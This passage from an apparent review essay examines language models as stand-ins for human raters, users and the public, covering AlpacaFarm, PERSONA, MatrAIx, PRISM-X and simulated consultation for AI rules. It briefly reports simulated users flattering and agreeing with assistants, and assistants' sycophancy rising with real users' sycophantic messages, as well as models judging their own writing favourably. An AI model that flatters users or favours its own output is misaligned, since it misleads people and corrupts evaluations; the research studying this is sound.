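| Source of the picks | How often a pick differs from the majority of three others | Over-optimization |
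|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, with random reversals | not reported | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters | 26% | No |
| 13 simulated raters, with random reversals | 43% | Yes, the strongest |
| Human raters | 35% | Yes |

The 13 raters produced over-optimization only when random reversals were added, and the lowest reversal rate that did so was 25 percent. The biggest differences among the raters came from which of three underlying models they used, so the panel mostly reflected differences among three models rather than 13 distinct raters.

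Reversing some of the simulator's picks at random imitates inconsistent raters, but not people who consistently want something else. If 80 percent of raters prefer reply A, reversing a quarter of the picks lowers its share to 65 percent (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20), and A still wins. The simulator was still good enough for comparing training methods, since eleven systems came out in nearly the same order as with human feedback (rank correlation 0.98). The human raters were also a narrow group, because Dubois and colleagues had chosen 16 of 34 candidates for agreeing with the researchers' own judgments.

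The noise that made the simulator realistic also made it worse for training an assistant. When people compared each assistant's replies with those of a reference model, the assistant trained on noisy simulated picks won 43 percent of the time, no better than the 44 percent it had won before this training. The win rate was 50 percent after training on picks from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55 percent after training on human picks. The noise therefore helps researchers study training methods but is a drawback for developers who want a good assistant.

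### Raters who disagree for good

Later projects tried to simulate lasting disagreement. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) used 1,586 personas based on US census data to produce 317,200 feedback pairs. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) used 200 digital twins from Twin-2K-500 to show how ordinary RLHF can misjudge a divided population.

People's picks between two replies show which one they prefer but are a poor measure of how much they prefer it. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer reply A with a strength of 1, and 30 percent prefer reply B with a strength of 3. The average preference for A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better for the population. In the standard model of such choices, someone with a preference of strength s picks their favorite with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). The first group then picks A 73 percent of the time and the second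 group 5 percent of the time, so A gets 53 percent of all picks. A reward model trained on these picks ranks A first. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable, and those tend to be the people who care most.

Their remedy trains the reward model only on which reply most people pick, not on the size of the majority. It ranks replies correctly if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. It would still choose A in the example above, because a small, strongly opposed minority makes the preferences asymmetrical. Among the 200 twins, it reduced the share of wrong rankings from about 12 to 8 percent.

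This test used the twins' own average as the correct ranking. That is a sensible use of simulated people, because a method can only be scored against a known answer and nobody knows the true average preference of real people. But the test can't show how badly RLHF misjudges the public. Two randomly chosen twins differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given reply, and Aouad and colleagues found that the remedy helped more when they artificially increased the differences.

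A rater's past judgments help a model represent that rater more than a description does. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained raters, who could prefer either reply or neither. They then gave four language models up to eight of a rater's earlier judgments and had the models predict new ones. This improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a generic judge. The rater's spoken explanations helped most, while records of clicks and reading time often made the predictions worse. Raters who diverged from the consensus were harder to predict, and a generic judge already represents these raters worst.

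*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also found that training on a rater's history worked much better than prompting, and that a short profile was unreliable. Demographic descriptions alone give even weaker results. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), simulated raters judged the safety of images for various demographic groups. Naming the group raised their average correlation with that group's ratings from 0.02 to 0.23, but the improvement was inconsistent. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) compared eight personas with eight human raters of abusive language, and six of the personas matched none of the human raters.

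High overall agreement can hide these failures, because much of it comes from easy cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that average agreement between 13 models and a human rater fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided people. The developer's choice of whose judgment to use matters most on the divisive texts.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A simulated rater that reproduced the original verdicts would have reproduced some of the noise in them. Asking human raters the same questions again would show which disagreements last, and those are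 the ones worth simulating.

Developers don't seem to regard simulated and human raters as interchangeable. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), simulated preferences do about as well as human ones in academic work, but leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Users for testing an assistant

A tester comparing two assistants to see which is better needs simulated users with accurate average reactions. If the goal is to learn who gives up, misunderstands or gets hurt, the simulated users need to differ from one another as real people do, and include unusual people.

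Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) built MatrAIx, the largest collection of simulated users, for testing AI systems and other digital products. It has 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, although the records don't correspond to those people. Each record has up to 1,290 attributes. For the synthetic records, a program draws the attributes one at a time, taking account of earlier ones. For example, a persona's first language and region affect its level of English, and a native English speaker can't be listed as speaking no English.

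The public release contains about a million records. Around 600,000 come from sources about real people, and more than half of those are Wikipedia biographies, whose subjects are not typical users. Li and colleagues chose the synthetic records to bring the whole release closer to world statistics on age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. They did not aim to match the world on combinations of the other attributes.

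A model plays each persona in a survey, a chat, a website or an app. To check that the personas affected behavior, Li and colleagues tested ten attributes, such as using emoji or writing comments in computer code. Half the personas had the attribute and half had its opposite. When Claude Opus 4.8 played the personas, the behavior matched the persona in 366 of 400 trials, though the same model also judged the results. With GPT-5.6-sol, it matched in 317, and the model failed to produce a convincingly long-winded persona in all four settings. Like the ADHD personas, these personas were opposite extremes, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would play ordinary users.

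The results of the product tests depended heavily on the choice of model. On one product page, the share of personas choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2 to 93.9 percent across three models playing the same personas. With about 1,000 personas per model, sampling error would be at most about 3 percentage points. Across the 88 answers that could be compared, two models playing the same persona typically agreed about as often as they would by chance.

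Some persona effects were consistent across models. In a test of financial software, all three models put personas at four levels of trust in the same order. But in a test of a meal-planning chatbot, none of 82 persona attributes had a statistically detectable relation to whether GPT 5.5's personas expected to follow the plan. Li and colleagues conclude that results about people should count as hypotheses until humans have done the same task. They also warn against using one model for both the persona and the assistant, since a good rating might only mean that the model favors its own writing.

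MatrAIx has no comparison with how real users behave, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for conversations. In that study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four assistants and ranked them without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each person, using their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In an easier version, GPT-4o read the person's real conversations and only ranked the assistants.

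| | Correlation with people's overall scores for the four assistants | Agreement with the person's own ranking (Kendall's tau) | Picked the person's favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32% |
| The person's own ratings | | 0.57 | 69% |
| Chance | | 0 | 25% |

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one reverses the other. There were only four assistants, and people clearly preferred two of them, so one simulated judge with average tastes could have matched the high overall scores. For individuals, GPT-4o was much closer to chance than to the person's own ratings.

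The simulated users also strongly favored the assistant listed first, which people did not. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the first assistant best in 45 percent of trials and the last in 7 percent. People ranked the first best in 24 percent and the last in 29 percent. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, so this bias didn't distort the overall ranking. If a tester always listed the new version first, the bias would favor it regardless of its quality.

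The simulated conversations were less varied than human ones, especially about emotional wellbeing. Simulated users favored long-standing topics such as remote work, while only real people brought up abortion or recent news. Simulated users were also far more sycophantic, flattering the assistant and agreeing with it too readily. They averaged 3.4 on a sycophancy scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.2 for real people.

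The assistants responded differently to simulated users than to human ones. In human conversations, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to bring a more sycophantic reply, so each side encouraged the other. When the user was simulated, such a message tended to bring a less sycophantic reply. A developer who used these simulated users to test whether an assistant becomes more sycophantic over long conversations could therefore miss that it does so with real people.

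Kirk and colleagues used a fairly simple prompt and an old model. Base-model simulators that write more like people might reduce the differences in style, but they wouldn't necessarily be better at predicting what a particular user wants. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four model judges had access to the same material as real users of a personalized research tool. Their predictions of whether users would be satisfied were no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

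Simulated users are good for finding broken pages and dead ends, which a developer can confirm without knowing how common they are. They can also help rank assistants that differ clearly. The evidence doesn't support using them to estimate how many customers will pay, or to certify that an assistant is safe for people in distress.

### Publics for choosing rules

Developers also need rules for matters such as when an assistant should refuse a request or what it may remember about a user. Some proposals for involving the public in setting them use language models to predict the views of people who have taken part, while others use models in place of people who were never consulted. The two uses are easy to confuse because both produce answers on the public's behalf.

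In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues use a language model to predict the views of real participants. In their trial, 100 US residents answered questions about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The model then wrote statements that might appeal to groups of participants and predicted how each person would rate them. The aim was to choose a slate of five statements, each representing 20 people. Roughly speaking, a slate is unfair if there is a group of 20 people who would all rate the same alternative statement higher than any of them rates their assigned one. They prove that their procedure avoids this if the model writes statements and predicts ratings well enough.

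This use needs person-by-item signal, the stable part of someone's view on a particular question. If the model predicts nearly the same rating for everyone, it can't find the 20 people who want something different. But errors can be corrected, because the participants are real people who can see the slate of statements. Fish and colleagues, for example, had people rate how well the statements represented them.

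In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) train models to speak for individuals in a search for consensus. They judge a representative by whether the process gives an equivalent result when the model replaces the person. This standard is looser than matching every answer, since some errors don't affect the outcome. It can also hide poor representation of people who would have lost anyway. If nine people in a group of ten want the same rule, the tenth person's representative could say almost anything without changing the result.

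*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) provides software in which personas based on national survey data deliberate with one another. The people behind those personas haven't been asked about the topic under discussion. In 75 percent of trials across three experiments, real members of the target audience preferred messages a model wrote with help from simulated focus groups to messages it wrote without them. This is good evidence that simulated groups can improve a draft, but it doesn't show what share of the audience would accept a rule. In these experiments too, real people made the final judgment.

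### A missed objection threshold

Decisions about a rule often depend on the people who dislike it most. Suppose a developer is considering a rule that lets its assistant alert a relative when a user seems to be in crisis. People rate the rule from 1 to 7, and anyone who rates it below 3 counts as objecting. The developer has promised to reconsider if more than 10 percent object.

Among real people, the average rating is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The objection line is one standard deviation below the average:

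(3 − 4.5) / 1.5 = −1

Under a normal curve, 16 percent of people fall below that line, so the developer should reconsider. Now suppose a simulation gets the average exactly right but keeps only 63 percent of the human standard deviation, as GPT-4.1's digital twins did in the 19 studies. The standard deviation falls to 0.945:

(3 − 4.5) / 0.945 = −1.59

Only 6 percent of simulated people object, so the rule passes. It would also pass at any simulated spread below about 78 percent of the human spread.

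Simulating more respondents wouldn't help. With 1,000 simulated respondents, the estimate is still 6 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But a random sample of only 100 real people would include more than 10 objectors about 93 percent of the time.

The simulated average may also be wrong. If it were half a human standard deviation too high, a typical level shift for GPT-5-mini, only about 1 percent of simulated people would object. If it were too low by the same amount, 21 percent would object, and the developer would make the right decision because of an error in the average.

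A developer who knew how much human ratings vary could stretch the simulated ratings to match, and 16 percent of the simulated people would then object. But if simulated and real ratings correlate at 0.2, as they did on average in the 19 studies, only about 24 percent of those simulated objectors would match real people who object, compared with 16 percent if the developer picked people at random. Using the simulation to decide whom to invite to explain their objections would therefore be little better than inviting people at random.

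### Flattened groups and missing measurements

Objections often come from particular groups, but the normal curve describes the public as a whole. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that training causes two problems. Online text rarely identifies its author, so a model asked to answer as a blind person may draw on what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards likely answers, which makes simulated members of a group sound alike.

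If simulated members of a group answer too much alike, a developer choosing rules could mistake a disagreement within the group for a consensus. For example, real blind users might be divided over whether an assistant should describe strangers' faces, while simulated blind users nearly all give the reason most obvious to sighted people. Many studies don't specify a group at all. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 43 percent simulated an undifferentiated general population and only 35 percent explicitly discussed representativeness.

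A different objection, from Recht (2026) in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is that a forecast isn't a measurement. This would apply even to more varied personas. A forecast can be checked against what later happens, such as the count of ballots, but an opinion poll is supposed to measure something that exists now, and it isn't clear what that is or how to check it. Recht accepts that language models forecast well, including the results of some experiments, and sees no problem with making a forecast without talking to anyone.

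Some uses of simulated stakeholders can be checked against later events. A developer who simulates users to predict whether they will cancel their subscriptions after a change will soon find out if the prediction was right. But no later event will show whether the public considers a rule fair, so a developer who simulates public opinion can discover an error only by asking people.

The objection partly applies to surveys of real people, and Recht asks why anyone should trust an online panel either. Someone who has never thought about AI memory may invent an opinion when surveyed. But a real person can say that the question makes no sense to them. Researchers can also interview that person afterwards to find out what they meant, whereas a simulated respondent's explanation is more output from the same model.

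### Does consultation require people to take part?

Even if a model could predict perfectly how everyone would vote on a rule, publishing the prediction would not amount to holding the vote. Voters can change their minds after hearing an argument, propose an option nobody had listed, or refuse to take part. Afterward they can hold the organizers to the result. On this view, consultation makes a rule legitimate because people exercise some control over it, and even an accurate prediction doesn't give them that control.

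A developer who uses a simulation to catch mistakes is better off than one who never considers the public, but it is a problem to call the exercise consultation. A critic might reply that consultation mainly serves to inform the people in charge, so a good enough prediction would do. This objection has some merit, since ordinary surveys give respondents little control and many decisions about AI involve no consultation at all. But even Li and colleagues, who have good reason to promote simulated users, state that running them doesn't fulfill the obligation to consult the people a product affects.

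A person could also authorize a model to speak for them, as shareholders appoint proxies. Jarrett and colleagues' representatives would then have a claim to legitimacy that personas built from census data lack, provided people could see what the model said in their name and overrule it.

In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, a podcast about simulated focus groups, the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that political leaders will get their picture of public opinion from AI and then present it back to the public. The same could happen with AI rules if a company announces that the public supports a policy and people adjust their views to match what they think others believe.

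*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes another danger, which it calls results shopping. A party faction could run simulations until one supports its position. An AI developer could do the same just by switching models. If results varied between models as widely as they did in the MatrAIx test, the developer could report that a quarter of users would choose the paid plan or that nearly all would.

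### Where simulation is still worth using

Novelli and colleagues propose that a political party decide whether to simulate a focus group by first asking what the group is for. If the purpose is to learn how people form political views by talking to one another, the party needs real people, even when the stakes are low. If the purpose is to compare messages or options, the choice depends on how much harm a mistake would cause and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters. A generic persona may be acceptable for internal brainstorming. For the most consequential choices, a simulation can suggest what to test, but the decision also needs evidence from real people.

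The same scheme works for AI rules. A developer could reasonably use personas to find out which of five wordings are confusing, then test the best two on people. Simulated raters are cheap enough for this. Those in AlpacaFarm cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons, about a fiftieth of the price of human raters. The savings can pay for more human interviews, which can also be used to correct the simulated averages. Novelli and colleagues warn that routinely relying on simulations may erode the skill of running real focus groups, which a developer would need in order to notice that a simulation had gone wrong.

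Supporters also hope to learn the views of people whom surveys miss. An article from Harvard's Ash Center gives the example of married, retired men in rural Illinois who have no college degree and lost a job in the last recession. A model will give a plausible answer for any group, however small, and will answer follow-up questions immediately. But the evidence is weakest for such groups. Simulated answers are usually less accurate for small and disadvantaged groups, and there are few human answers to check them against. A simulation may help a researcher prepare better questions for the few members of a hard-to-reach group who can be found.

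Simulated stakeholders are best used to find objections that a developer has overlooked. An objection can be sound no matter who raises it. If one persona out of 1,000 points out that alerting a relative could endanger a user whose relative is violent, the developer can see the problem without knowing how many people share the concern. For this purpose, personas designed to cover many views would be better than a representative set.

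A lack of objections from the personas is much weaker evidence. Claudio Novelli told Karpas that language models imitate average behavior well and outliers badly, and that in politics outliers can shift other people's opinions. So the simulated public may not include anyone like the people who would object to the rule.
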